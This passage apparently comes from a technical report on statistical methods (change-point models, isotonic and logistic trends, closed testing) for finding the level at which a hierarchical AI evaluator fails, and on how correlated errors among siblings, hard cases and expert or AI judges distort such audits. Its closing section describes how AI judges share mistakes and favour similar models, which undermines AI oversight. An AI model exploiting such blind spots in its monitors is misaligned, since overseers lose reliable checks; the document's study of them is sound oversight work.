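These posterior probabilities assume that a change occurred. To drop that assumption, the operator adds a no-change model, which has the same form but a single beta term for all 600 audits. The data are about 29 times as likely under a change as under no change, so if the two had equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of no change is 3.3%.

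The prior on the rates affects this comparison more than it affects the location of the change. A working evaluator would very rarely have a rate of 60%, so an operator might prefer a prior with a = 1 and b = 19, which has a mean of 5%. The posterior probability of the third split then barely changes, from 94.5% to 94.9%, but the factor in favour of a change rises from 29 to about 164. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on implausibly high rates, and this penalises the two-rate model more because it draws two rates from that prior.

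Neither prior requires the rate to be higher nearer the root. An operator who wants to consider only increases toward the root can exclude the combinations in which λ_high is below λ_low.

### A false change point in raw rates

Change-point models give badly misleading results on raw disagreement rates. Suppose an expert audits 100 randomly chosen judgments at each level of the faultless five-level tree with ρ = 0.5. Every level has a local error rate of 2%, but inherited errors accumulate on the way up, so the expert should disagree with about 2, 5, 9, 15 and 22 judgments from leaves to root.

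The best split again comes after the third level, with an error rate of 5.3% below the split and 18.5% above it. The statistic is 21.6, higher than in the six-level example, where there really was a change. An operator would conclude that the evaluator breaks down at depth 1. The profile likelihood gives this split 63% of the weight and the one before it 34%, so the operator might be unsure which of two levels had failed but would have little doubt that one of them had.

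A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the test's null hypothesis is that all levels have the same rate, and the raw rates do differ. More audits would make it worse. With ten times as many audits and the same error shares, the statistic would be ten times as large.

Poor filtering can have a similar effect. In the earlier tree with a fault at depth 3 only, an expert who missed 30% of child errors would estimate local error rates of 2.0%, 12.8%, 9.0%, 13.0% and 18.4% from leaves to root. With 100 audits per level and error counts rounded to whole numbers, the best split falls between the leaves and depth 3, with a statistic of 14.0. That split would mark every level from depth 3 up to the root as faulty, when only depth 3 is.

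### A lasting rise or a fault at one level

Even with perfect filtering, the two-rate model can mislead if the fault affects just one level. A bad prompt for the chapter step, for example, would raise the local error rate for chapters without changing how well the evaluator judges the whole report from correct chapter verdicts. The single-level model is

$$
\lambda_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{high} & \text{if } i=j,\\ \lambda_{low} & \text{if } i\ne j,\end{cases}
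$$

and the operator tries each level j in turn. The statistic has the same form as before, except that it compares level j with all the other levels pooled together.

Suppose conditioned audits of the five-level tree with the fault at depth 3 find exactly the expected 2, 12, 2, 2 and 2 errors per 100, from leaves to root. The single-level model selects depth 3, with a statistic of 16.1. The lasting-rise model reaches only 1.5, because it averages the high count at depth 3 with the low counts above it. If the operator also allows the rate to fall toward the root, the best split has a statistic of 7.7 but groups the leaves with depth 3 as failing, even though the leaves work as well as the levels near the root.

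In the six-level example, by contrast, a lasting rise scores 16.3, while the best fault at one level scores only 4.2. Both models have two rates and one location to choose, so the operator can compare their likelihoods directly or include both kinds of fault in one posterior. However, the two models coincide if only the root has a raised rate, since no levels lie above it.

Real data do not always show clearly whether there was one change or two. In the Old English gloss of the Lindisfarne Gospels, some verbs end in *-s* and others in *-ð*, and scholars have used the proportions to infer where one scribe took over from another. Kashiwagi (1991), in *Bayesian Detection of Structural Changes*, analysed the counts for 13 sections. The *-ð* ending accounts for 29% of the verbs in the first four sections, 46% in the fifth and 19% in the rest. Three earlier analysts found one change, after section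 5. Smith (1980) found two, after sections 4 and 5, which makes the fifth section a separate block.

The two models above give almost equal statistics on the counts Kashiwagi printed, with 13.9 for one lasting change after section 5 and 13.1 for a deviation in section 5 alone. (This calculation is not in Kashiwagi's paper.) In an evaluation tree, a result this close would leave the operator unsure whether to repair one level or a group of levels.

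A more general model lets the rate change twice, so it can rise at one level and fall at a later one. This covers a run of failing levels in the middle of a tree, but it has three rates to estimate, and there are ten ways to place the two changes in a six-level tree. Kashiwagi warned that choosing the number of changes by maximum likelihood overestimates it, because each extra rate improves the fit even when it captures only noise. The estimate can also depend heavily on other assumptions. In 1980, Smith allowed at most two changes in the Lindisfarne text and put the probability of exactly two at 93%, while Kashiwagi allowed up to twelve and put it at 21%. Kashiwagi suggested that different assumptions about the rates and a different correction for overfitting might explain the gap.

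Operators can look for changes in the propagation probability in the same way, by counting the wrong verdicts at each level among judgments with exactly one wrong child. These counts also include the parents' own errors, so the model would need to replace the single error rate with the formula for one wrong child, 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρ).

### How large the statistic has to be

If the rate is constant and an operator picks one split before seeing the data, G exceeds 3.84, the usual chi-squared threshold for one extra parameter, in about 5% of audits. That threshold is too low when the operator searches for the best split, because each split offers another chance of a large value. With six equally audited levels and large samples, the largest of the five statistics would exceed 3.84 in roughly one audit in six even if the rate were constant. A 5% false-alarm rate would require a threshold of a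 little over 6.

That figure is only a guide. Ellenberger and colleagues note that large-sample approximations are inaccurate when there are few observations or events are rare, and an evaluator that works well makes few errors. The operator can simulate a threshold for the actual audit:

1. Keep the number of audits at each level and the total number of errors, which is 37 in the six-level example.
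2. Distribute the 37 errors at random among the 600 audits.
3. Calculate G for every split and record the largest value.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the value that only 5% of the simulated audits exceed.

Fixing the total means the operator doesn't have to guess the true error rate. The simulation must also include every choice the operator makes with the real data. If the operator tests for single-level faults as well as lasting rises, step 3 must take the largest value across both.

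Ellenberger and colleagues advise against simulated probabilities because two analysts could get different answers from the same data. Saving the random seed largely solves this, but an exact calculation is also feasible. Worsley (1983), in *The Power of Likelihood Ratio and Cumulative Sum Tests for a Change*, found a simple way to do it step by step. Suppose the operator wants the probability that every G stays below some value t. For each split k, this limits the number of errors below the split to a range from a_k to b_k. Let F_k(v) be the probability that all the splits up to k respect their limits, given v errors in the first k levels. Then, for any v allowed at the next split,

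$$
F_{k+1}(v)=\sum_{u=a_k}^{b_k}F_k(u)\,h_k(u,v),
$$

where h_k(u, v) is the probability that u of the v errors in the first k + 1 levels fall in the first k, if all the errors are distributed at random. The calculation starts at the leaves and ends at the root, where v is the total number of errors.

In a small audit with few errors, the statistic of an exact test can take only a limited number of values, and often none of them gives a false-alarm rate close to 5%. The test then has to use a stricter threshold, so it misses more real changes. Ellenberger and colleagues reduce this loss of power by ranking data sets with the same G by whether they show signs of further changes on either side of the split.

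Another common statistic, the *cumulative sum*, compares the running total of errors with the total expected at a constant rate. In the six-level example, the first three levels have 7 of the 37 errors, but a constant rate would have given them 18.5. That shortfall of 11.5 is the largest at any split, so this method also puts the change after level 3. Worsley found that the likelihood-ratio test was slightly less likely than the cumulative-sum test to detect a change near the middle of a sequence, but much more likely to detect one near the ends. The likelihood ratio is therefore the safer choice if the operator suspects the root, which is at one end of the sequence.

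Pettitt found in small-sample simulations, however, that a cumulative-sum estimate was generally better than maximum likelihood at locating a change. The two methods disagreed when Ellenberger and colleagues looked at 14 approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, in order of approval, to estimate when companies began to publish all their trials. The likelihood ratio put the change after the tenth drug, and the cumulative sum after the seventh.

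### Few levels and few root audits

Most change-point theory assumes a long sequence with many observations on each side of the change. An evaluation tree may have only five or six levels, so one side may have just one. With so few levels, it is also hard to tell a sudden rise from a gradual one, which the next section covers.

Adding observations far from the change does little to locate it. In Yao (1987), *Approximating the Distribution of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of the Change-Point*, as in Hinkley's earlier work, the error in the estimated position does not shrink to zero as the sequence grows on both sides. The number of levels in the tree is fixed, but an operator can run more audits at each level, and extra audits next to the suspected split help locate it. An operator could therefore start with a small audit of every level and then concentrate on the two or three levels next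 to the likely splits.

The strength of the evidence for one split over the others depends heavily on sample size. If every count in the six-level example were a fifth as large, with the same error shares, the statistic would fall from 16.3 to 3.3 and the third split would have 40% of the profile likelihood (ignoring that errors come in whole numbers). That split would still be the best guess, but the operator would have no good evidence of a change.

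Usable audits are usually scarcest at the root. Suppose the five deeper levels each show exactly 2 errors in 100 audits, while the root's true local error rate is 10%. With 100 usable root audits, the final split would pass a threshold of 6.3 only if at least 8 of them found errors, which would happen 79% of the time. With 10, at least 3 would have to find errors, which would happen only 7% of the time. Ten root audits would also find no errors 35% of the time, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that the final synthesis works.

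Short sequences can also produce plausible but uncertain locations. Ellenberger and colleagues studied infections in 26 boys who had pins fitted through the skin in foot surgery. After the 17th case, the hospital introduced a new way of caring for the pins, but the best split came after the 11th. They suggest that staff may already have tried parts of the new procedure by then. But even in their more sensitive test, a pattern at least this strong had a 5.7% probability of occurring without any change, so chance could also explain the location.

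### The steepest fall within a single run

Change-point models pool many audits, but researchers have also used a simpler rule to find the decisive error in one run of an AI agent. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) score each step by its *progress advantage*. A step scores well if a language model is more likely to produce the same words and tool calls after reinforcement learning than before it. Oh and colleagues place the error where the running total of these scores falls most steeply, which is the step with the lowest score.

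This rule resembles the single-level model more than the lasting-rise model. Suppose six steps score 0.4, 0.3, −0.5, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.5. A change-point model would put the change after the second step, when the scores turn negative and stay negative. The lowest score is at the fifth step, so the rule would miss a mistake at the third step that had made all the later steps worse.

The score should offer some protection against this. In theory, it measures how good an action is compared with what the model would typically achieve from the same position, so a step should not score badly just because earlier steps left the agent in a bad position. Conditioning an audit on correct children serves a similar purpose. But the theory assumes that reinforcement learning has brought the model close to its optimum, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge they can hardly test for publicly released models.

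The rule was tested on the 184 failed runs in Who&When. On the logs from the hand-designed team of agents, it performed about as well as AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors, without any training for the task. But these runs always contained an error to find. The rule has no equivalent of the no-change model, so it would also select a lowest-scoring step in a flawless run. An operator who applied it to a whole batch of evaluations would have to determine separately which verdicts were wrong.

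## Monotone-trend models over depth

In some evaluators, a small rise in the local error rate at every level is more plausible than a jump at one. Each report leaves out some detail, so a judgment three steps from the source documents may be slightly harder than one two steps away. Wu and colleagues described the mismatch between training inputs and real ones as more severe higher in the tree, which could also make the error rate rise gradually. A jump is more likely where the evaluator changes abruptly, such as when it uses a different model or prompt from one level upward.

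Both kinds of model usually assume that the rate never falls toward the root, which is doubtful when the levels do different kinds of work. In the bus report, judging a chapter from its claim verdicts isn't necessarily harder than checking a claim against its source. In some of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' tests, solving short lists, the deeper operation, was less accurate than merging the results. An operator should look at what each level does to decide whether to assume an order, and should make that decision before looking at the error counts.

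### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting rates that never fall from one level to the next, without assuming a particular shape. If the expert finds a share y_i of errors in n_i audits at level i, it chooses the fitted rates to minimise

$$
\sum_i n_i(\hat\lambda_i-y_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\lambda_1\le\hat\lambda_2\le\dots\le\hat\lambda_L .
$$

For error counts, this is also the maximum-likelihood fit among all curves that never fall, as Oron and Flournoy (2017) note in *Centered Isotonic Regression*. They describe the usual way to compute it, the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm*. On the six-level audit from the previous section, with 2, 3, 2, 9, 11 and 10 errors per 100 from leaves to root, it works as follows:

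1. Start at the leaves and move up until a rate falls. Level 2 has 3% and level 3 has 2%.
2. Pool those two levels. They have 5 errors in 200 audits, so both get 2.5%.
3. Check the pooled rate against the level below. The leaves have 2%, so the order holds. If they had 3%, the algorithm would pool all three levels.
4. Continue upward. The rate next falls between level 5 (11%) and the root (10%), which have 21 errors in 200 audits, so both get 10.5%.
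5. Stop when no rate falls.

The fitted rates are 2, 2.5, 2.5, 9, 10.5 and 10.5%.

The pooled rate weights each level by its number of audits, so when the root has few audits, its estimate comes mostly from the level below. With 1 error in 10 root audits, levels 5 and 6 would both get 12/110, or 10.9%. Pooling helps if the true rates are in order, but it could hide a root that works well.

The fit can also make noise look like a trend. If the expert found 6, 4, 5, 3, 5 and 7 errors per 100 from the deepest level up, the algorithm would estimate error rates of 4.5% for the four deepest levels and 5% and 7% for the next two. Counts like these would not be unusual if every level had a 5% error rate.

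If the order assumption is wrong, the algorithm can hide a serious fault. In the five-level tree with a fault at depth 3 only, the expected counts are 2, 12, 2, 2 and 2. The fit gives 2% for the leaves and 4.5% for every other level, so an operator with a 5% tolerance would miss the fault.

A flat stretch in the fit means the observed rates did not rise there, but it does not show that the true rates are equal. For dose experiments, Oron and Flournoy place the pooled value at a point between the doses and draw a rising line through it. In simulations with 80 observations over five doses, their method roughly halved the mean squared error on smooth curves but more than doubled it on staircase-shaped ones, counting only cases where its estimates differed from those of the ordinary fit. The ordinary fit suits a tree better because a tree has no levels between whole numbers.

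### Logistic trend and the Cochran–Armitage test

A logistic trend makes a stronger assumption, that the log-odds of an error rise by the same amount at each level:

$$
\log\frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}=\alpha+\beta i .
$$

In the six-level example, β is 0.38, so the odds of a new error grow by about 46% per level. The table compares the fitted rates with those from isotonic regression and from the best step.

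| Level | Errors per 100 audits | Step | Isotonic | Logistic trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leaves) | 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 9 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| 6 (root) | 10 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 12.4% |

The *Cochran–Armitage test* asks only whether there is a trend. The operator gives each level a score D_i, usually its number, and computes

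$$
T=\frac{\sum_i m_i(D_i-\bar D)}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\sum_i n_i(D_i-\bar D)^2}},
$$

where m_i is the number of errors at level i, p̄ is the overall error rate and D̄ is the average score, weighted by audits. Here T is 3.53. A constant rate would produce a value at least this high in only about one audit in 5,000.

This test looks for a straight-line slope on the chosen scores, as Hothorn and Schaarschmidt (2020) point out in *A modified Armitage test*, although researchers often treat it as a test for any rising pattern. The choice of scores matters because depth has no natural unit. If every judgment has three children, an operator might score each level by the number of leaves below one judgment, which gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243. These scores make the result depend mostly on the root, and T falls to 2.66.

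The test is also weak when the rate jumps early and then levels off. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt give an example from a trial of an antifungal cream, which cured 36% of patients at a strength of 0%, 79% at 1%, 69% at 2% and 65% at 4%. They fitted logistic trends with three sets of scores, and none was significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but a comparison of the 0% group with the other groups pooled was highly significant. An evaluator that worked well at the leaves and equally badly everywhere else would produce the same pattern.

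A significant T doesn't show that the rise is gradual either. The six-level counts give a high T even though a single step fits them well.

### Setting a tolerance

If the rate rises at every level, no level marks the start of the failure until the operator sets a tolerance. The failure point is then the deepest level whose fitted rate exceeds the tolerance. Every level nearer the root exceeds it too, because the fitted rates never fall. In the six-level example, the answer depends on both the tolerance and the model:

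| Tolerance | Step | Isotonic | Logistic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| 5% | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| 8% | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 9.5% | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 12% | None | None | Level 6 |

With the logistic trend, someone who chose the tolerance after seeing the results could put the failure point at almost any level. The operator should therefore set the tolerance before the audit, ideally based on how much harm a wrong verdict at each level would do.

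### The lowest effective dose

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they look for the lowest dose of a chemical that has an effect. They compare several dose groups with an untreated control group and usually expect the effect to grow with the dose. D. A. Williams published a widely used test for this in 1971 and extended it in 1972. For each dose i, it computes

$$
t_i=\frac{\hat\mu_i-\bar y_0}{s\sqrt{1/n_i+1/n_0}},
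$$

where μ̂_i is the isotonic estimate of the average response at that dose, ȳ_0 is the average in the control group, s is the standard deviation within groups, and n_i and n_0 are the group sizes. The toxicologist tests the highest dose first. If it differs significantly from the control, the toxicologist tests the next lower dose, and stops at the first one that does not. The lowest effective dose is the last one that passed.

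Pooling tends to raise the estimate for the highest dose even when the chemical has no effect, so an ordinary t-test would give too many false positives. Software documented on RDocumentation uses Williams's tabulated critical values, which depend on the dose's position in the order. It uses the ordinary t value only for the lowest dose.

The order of testing limits false alarms. Suppose the two lowest doses have no effect. The toxicologist can wrongly name one of them only if the test of the second-lowest dose gives a false positive, because otherwise the search stops there. That false positive occurs at most 5% of the time, so the chance of naming a dose that is too low is also at most 5%, however many doses there are.

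*Closed test procedures for the comparison of dose groups* (2020) describes a simpler version that compares one dose at a time with the control, without pooling. An auditor can treat the leaves as the control and use Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. In the six-level example, the one-sided p-values are 0.017 for the root, 0.009 for level 5 and 0.029 for level 4. The search stops at level 3, which has the same number of errors as the leaves, so level 4 is the lowest level found to differ from them.

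Leaves are a poor control if they fail too. If they had a 10% error rate, a level with the same rate would look normal. An earlier version of the evaluator, audited at the same level, would be a better baseline.

Starting at the root also makes the search depend on the root's result, so with only ten usable root audits it would often stop immediately, even if the levels below had clearly failed. *Closed test procedures* also considers a version that tests all the remaining doses together at each step. This version can continue on strong evidence from lower doses, but it assumes that higher doses are at least as bad.

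Both searches can miss a real effect when that assumption is false. In one of the paper's simulations, the response at the highest dose fell most of the way back to the control level. The one-at-a-time search found the real effect at the middle dose in only 19% of runs, and the joint version found it in 62%. Dunnett's test, which compares each dose with the control without assuming an order, found it in 81%. A fault confined to one middle level of an evaluation tree creates the same problem, because a search that starts at a healthy root will usually stop before reaching it.

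### Levels that pass and levels that are sound

When a level doesn't differ significantly from the baseline, the audit may have been too small. If the leaves have a 2% local error rate and level 3 has 5%, Fisher's test with 100 audits of each would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. Smaller audits would miss such differences more often, so an operator who treated every non-significant level as sound could pass more levels by checking less.

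To show that a level is sound, the operator has to reverse the test and check whether the level's error rate is significantly below the tolerance. Two searches give an interval for the failure point. One starts at the root and moves down as long as each level's error rate is significantly above the tolerance. The other starts at the leaves and moves up as long as each level's error rate is significantly below it. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the levels that neither search rules out contain the failure point at least 90% of the time, provided that one exists.

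For the six-level counts, exact binomial tests give these intervals:

| Tolerance | Levels shown to be above it | Levels shown to be below it | Possible failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 to 6 | None | 1 to 4 |
| 5% | 5 and 6 | None | 1 to 5 |
| 6% | None | None | Any level, or none |
| 8% | None | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6, or none |

The intervals are wide because 100 audits per level give only a rough estimate of a low error rate. With 400 audits per level and the same error shares, level 4 would be the only possible failure point at a 5% tolerance.

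A logistic trend gives a narrower interval because it assumes the shape of the curve. With 100 audits per level, the fitted curve crosses 5% between levels 3 and 4, and a 90% interval for the crossing runs from about level 2 to just above level 4. But that interval may be unreliable if the true rates rise in a step. Oron and Flournoy found a similar problem with intervals that used straight lines between doses. On staircase-shaped curves with 80 observations, their nominal 90% intervals for a target dose contained the true value only 69% or 74% of the time, depending on the method.

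### Choosing between a step and a trend

On the six-level counts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 12.9 for the logistic trend and 16.3 for the best step. Isotonic regression gives 16.6, the maximum for any nondecreasing curve, so the best step fits almost as well as any such curve can.

The counts are about 5.5 times as likely under the step model as under the trend model, but the operator picked the best of five possible splits. Dividing by five as a rough correction for that choice leaves a ratio of 1.1, so the data provide little evidence for one model over the other.

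More audits would make a real step easier to detect. Suppose the true rates are 2.3% at the three deepest levels and 10% above them, and the operator accepts a step only if it beats the trend by more than a factor of five. A normal approximation gives the operator about a 60% chance of correctly choosing the step with 100 audits per level, and about a 90% chance with 300.

With two levels, a step and a trend both fit any rise perfectly, so no number of audits can separate them. With three levels and a jump from 2.3% to 10% after the leaves, the operator would need nearly 400 audits per level for a 90% chance of choosing correctly between them. This figure uses a factor of two because there are only two possible splits.

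At a 5% tolerance, both models put the failure point in the example at level 4, but the repair may still differ. A step is a reason to look for something that changed at that level, while a trend suggests a problem that builds up across levels, such as lost detail. If the problem builds up, a shallower tree or fuller reports might work better than a new prompt for level 4.

### Propagation that looks like a trend

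Raw disagreement rates distort trend models even more easily than change-point models, because inherited errors tend to accumulate gradually. In the faultless five-level tree with ρ = 0.5, isotonic regression returns the raw rates unchanged because they already rise at every level. With 100 audits per level, the Cochran–Armitage statistic is 5.1, far above the value in the six-level example.

The logistic trend also fits these counts better than any single step, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 27.9 against 21.6. An operator who chose the better-fitting model could therefore still infer a decline that doesn't exist.

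Filtering removes this false trend only if the expert reliably catches wrong child judgments. If the expert missed 30% of them in the same tree, the estimated local error rates would be 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 6.2 and 9.1%. The log-odds would rise by about 0.4 per level, which is almost exactly linear, as a logistic trend assumes, and nearly the same slope as in the six-level example. A test of fit would not detect the mistake, so an operator who finds a smooth rise should measure the expert's miss rate with planted errors before trusting the trend.

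## How correlated errors move the estimated failure point

Most of the calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but an evaluator that overlooks the season in one bus test will probably overlook it in the next. Siblings may fail together, a difficult case may cause errors at several levels, and the expert may miss the same things as the evaluator. An expert who audits many judgments from the same tree also learns less than they would from the same number of independent judgments. These problems shift the estimated failure point in different ways and need different remedies.

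### Errors shared by siblings

Sibling judgments often share a model, a prompt and a source. If three claims in the range chapter cite the same summer test, the evaluator may well get all three right or all three wrong. This correlation leaves the average error rate among the claims unchanged but concentrates the errors under fewer parents.

Suppose 22% of child judgments are wrong, each parent has three children, and ρ is 0.5. If siblings err independently, 1 − (1 − 0.11)³ = 29.5% of parents inherit an error. If siblings are always right or wrong together, 22% of parents have three wrong children and the rest have none. A parent with three wrong children inherits none of their errors 12.5% of the time, so only 19.3% of parents inherit an error. The share falls to 11% if all three children make the same mistake and the parent accepts or rejects it once.

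An operator who corrects raw disagreement rates with the independence formula therefore subtracts too many inherited errors. If the parent step has a local error rate of 12% and its children's errors are perfectly correlated, the raw rate is 28.9%. The formula attributes slightly more than this to the children and gives a local error rate of −0.8%, so the parent's fault is not visible in the estimate.

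The distortion is larger near the root, where there are more inherited errors to subtract. Suppose the five-level tree has a local error rate of 2% at the three deepest levels and 12% at depth 1 and the root, again with perfectly correlated siblings. The raw error rates from leaves to root are 2.0%, 3.7%, 5.2%, 16.0% and 24.3%. Correcting them as if siblings were independent gives local estimates of 2.0%, 0.8%, −0.3%, 9.1% and 2.8%. The operator would repair depth 1 and leave the root alone, although both have a local error rate of 12%.

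Estimates from pooled traces err in the opposite direction. The correction divides by the share of judgments whose children are all correct, which it takes to be 0.78³, or 47%, by assuming that siblings' errors are independent. If those errors are perfectly correlated, the true share is 78%, so a local error rate of 12% would appear as 19.7%.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and there seem to be no measurements of sibling errors in evaluation trees. The closest evidence comes from several models judging the same item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290, also far more than independent errors would have produced. The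 average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

If the siblings' errors in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.39, the independence formula would estimate the 12% local error rate at about 7%. This calculation assumes that all three siblings have the same outcome in 39% of cases and err independently in the rest.

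Assigning siblings to different models may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In that benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Two models that read the same misleading test report could easily misread it in the same way.

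A better remedy is to check all the children of each audited parent and count how many are wrong. This shows the operator how often errors coincide, without any assumption about independence. Sibling correlation alone does not bias a filtering audit, because the parents it keeps have no wrong children. It also reduces the work of filtering, since 78% of parents in the example would be usable instead of 47%.

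### Hard cases that persist across levels

Filtering produces an unrepresentative sample when some cases are hard at every level. A consultant's report full of unfamiliar engineering may cause mistakes in the claim checks, the chapter verdicts and the final synthesis. A filtering audit drops most judgments on such reports because the judgments below them contain errors, so the remaining sample is easier than the evaluator's real workload.

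Suppose the five-level tree fails from depth 3 up to the root, but only on hard cases, which make up 20% of trees. Hard cases have a local error rate of 30% at each failing level, the other trees have a rate of 2% at every level, and ρ is 0.5. The average local error rate over all trees is then 7.6% at each failing level. The table shows what an expert who makes no mistakes would find in a filtering audit.

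| Depth | Average over all trees | Filtering audit | Hard trees among usable judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (leaves) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4.3% | 8% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 2% |
| 0 (root) | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Filtering at depth 3 affects both groups equally because their leaves are equally reliable. One level higher, hard trees are much less likely to have all three children right, so few of them remain after filtering, and almost none remain at the root.

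A lasting failure therefore looks like a fault at one level. With 400 usable audits per level at these rates, the single-level model from the section on change points has a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 17, compared with only about 5 for the lasting-rise model. The operator would confidently repair only depth 3.

The filtering figures strictly fit the definition of the local error rate, but an operator planning a repair wants to know how often the step would fail on the whole workload if its children were right. The two rates are equal only if difficulty does not persist from level to level.

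Demographers call this kind of selection *frailty*. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their natural capacity for long life. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly hardy. Standard methods don't account for this, so they underestimate how fast individuals age.

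Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released convicts, some reformed and some not, whose individual risks of reoffending stay constant. 80% of the group has a risk of 0.06 per unit of time, and the rest has a risk of 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01 as the high-risk people reoffend and leave the group. Someone who saw only the group's rate might conclude that each person becomes safer with time. In a filtering audit, the level of the tree takes the place of time, and a tree leaves the sample when its children contain an error.

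Selection can also hide a gradual decline in accuracy. Vaupel and Yashin show that the death rate of a mixed population can rise more slowly than the rate in either of its groups. Similarly, a filtering audit could show a flat error curve even if the evaluator gets worse toward the root on every kind of case.

In another of their examples, better medical care for the young can make care for the old look less successful, because more frail people survive to old age. An operator might see the same effect after a repair. If the repair at depth 3 cut the local error rate on hard cases to 2%, more of those cases would pass the filter, and the measured error rate at depth 2 would rise from 4.3% to 7.6%. The repair would appear to have damaged depth 2, although nothing there had changed.

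Persistent difficulty can also look like propagation. Suppose the parent step at depth 2 ignored every child error, so that the true ρ was zero at that level only. Parents with a wrong child would still be wrong more often, because more of them would come from hard trees. Comparing parents with one wrong child to parents with none would give an estimated ρ of about 11%.

A substitution audit avoids this selection because the expert corrects the wrong child reports and keeps the tree. In the example, the estimate would be 7.6% at every failing level. For this to work, the expert must start from randomly chosen judgments and be able to supply correct reports even in the hard cases. If the expert abandoned half of the hard trees, the estimate would be 5.1%. The parent step must also respond to corrected reports as it would to reports that its children got right themselves.

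If substitution takes too many resources, the operator can sort trees by features that predict difficulty, such as subject or length. In the example, filtering within each group would give rates of 30% and 2%. Weighting these by the groups' original shares, 20% and 80%, recovers the overall rate of 7.6%. But the operator must recognise the hard cases in advance, and at the root only about one usable judgment in 165 would come from a hard tree.

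### Errors shared by expert and evaluator

A level looks better than it is when the expert makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. For example, if neither knows that heating reduces an electric bus's range in winter, both will accept an inflated figure, and the audit will count the verdict as right.

When the expert misses the same share of errors at every level, the evidence weakens but the estimated failure point stays the same. In the six-level example, the audit found 2, 3, 2, 9, 11 and 10 errors per 100 from leaves to root, which gave a statistic of 16.3. If those were the true numbers and the expert missed 37.5% of them at every level, the statistic would fall to about 10, still above the threshold of a little over 6, and the best split would not move.

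The result is different if the expert misses a larger share of errors closer to the root. Suppose the expert misses no errors at the leaves, 15% at the next level, then 30%, 45%, 60%, and 75% at the root. The average miss rate is again 37.5%, but the expert would find about 2, 2.6, 1.4, 5, 4.4 and 2.5 errors per 100, from leaves to root. The statistic for the true split falls to about 2, so the failure would probably go undetected.

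Misses could well increase in this way. Checking the verdict on a whole report takes longer than checking one claim, so an expert in a hurry may rely on the evaluator's summaries. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' tests did better when reviewing a model's evidence than when working from scratch, but seeing that evidence could also lead an expert to repeat the model's mistakes.

In the section on conditioned audits, missed errors in the children made shallow levels look worse. That calculation assumed that the expert judged every parent correctly. If the expert accepts both the wrong winter claim and the chapter that relies on it, the chapter enters the filtered sample and counts as sound, which makes shallow levels look better. The net bias depends on whether the expert notices the mistake when it reappears higher up.

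Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of true cases with no false positives, and the new test detects 80% of true cases. If the two tests err independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, the new test appears to detect 96%.

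In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two new tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same problem arises when comparing two levels of an evaluation tree if the expert tends to make the same errors as the evaluator at only one level. Standard corrections do not solve this problem, as all the methods tested in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly in the scenarios with correlated errors.

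Replacing the expert with another language model makes shared errors more likely. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine of their judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge that shares a wrong belief with the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as right.

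Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and the pattern holds for newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies among the six frontier judges tested, and 0.07 between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge.

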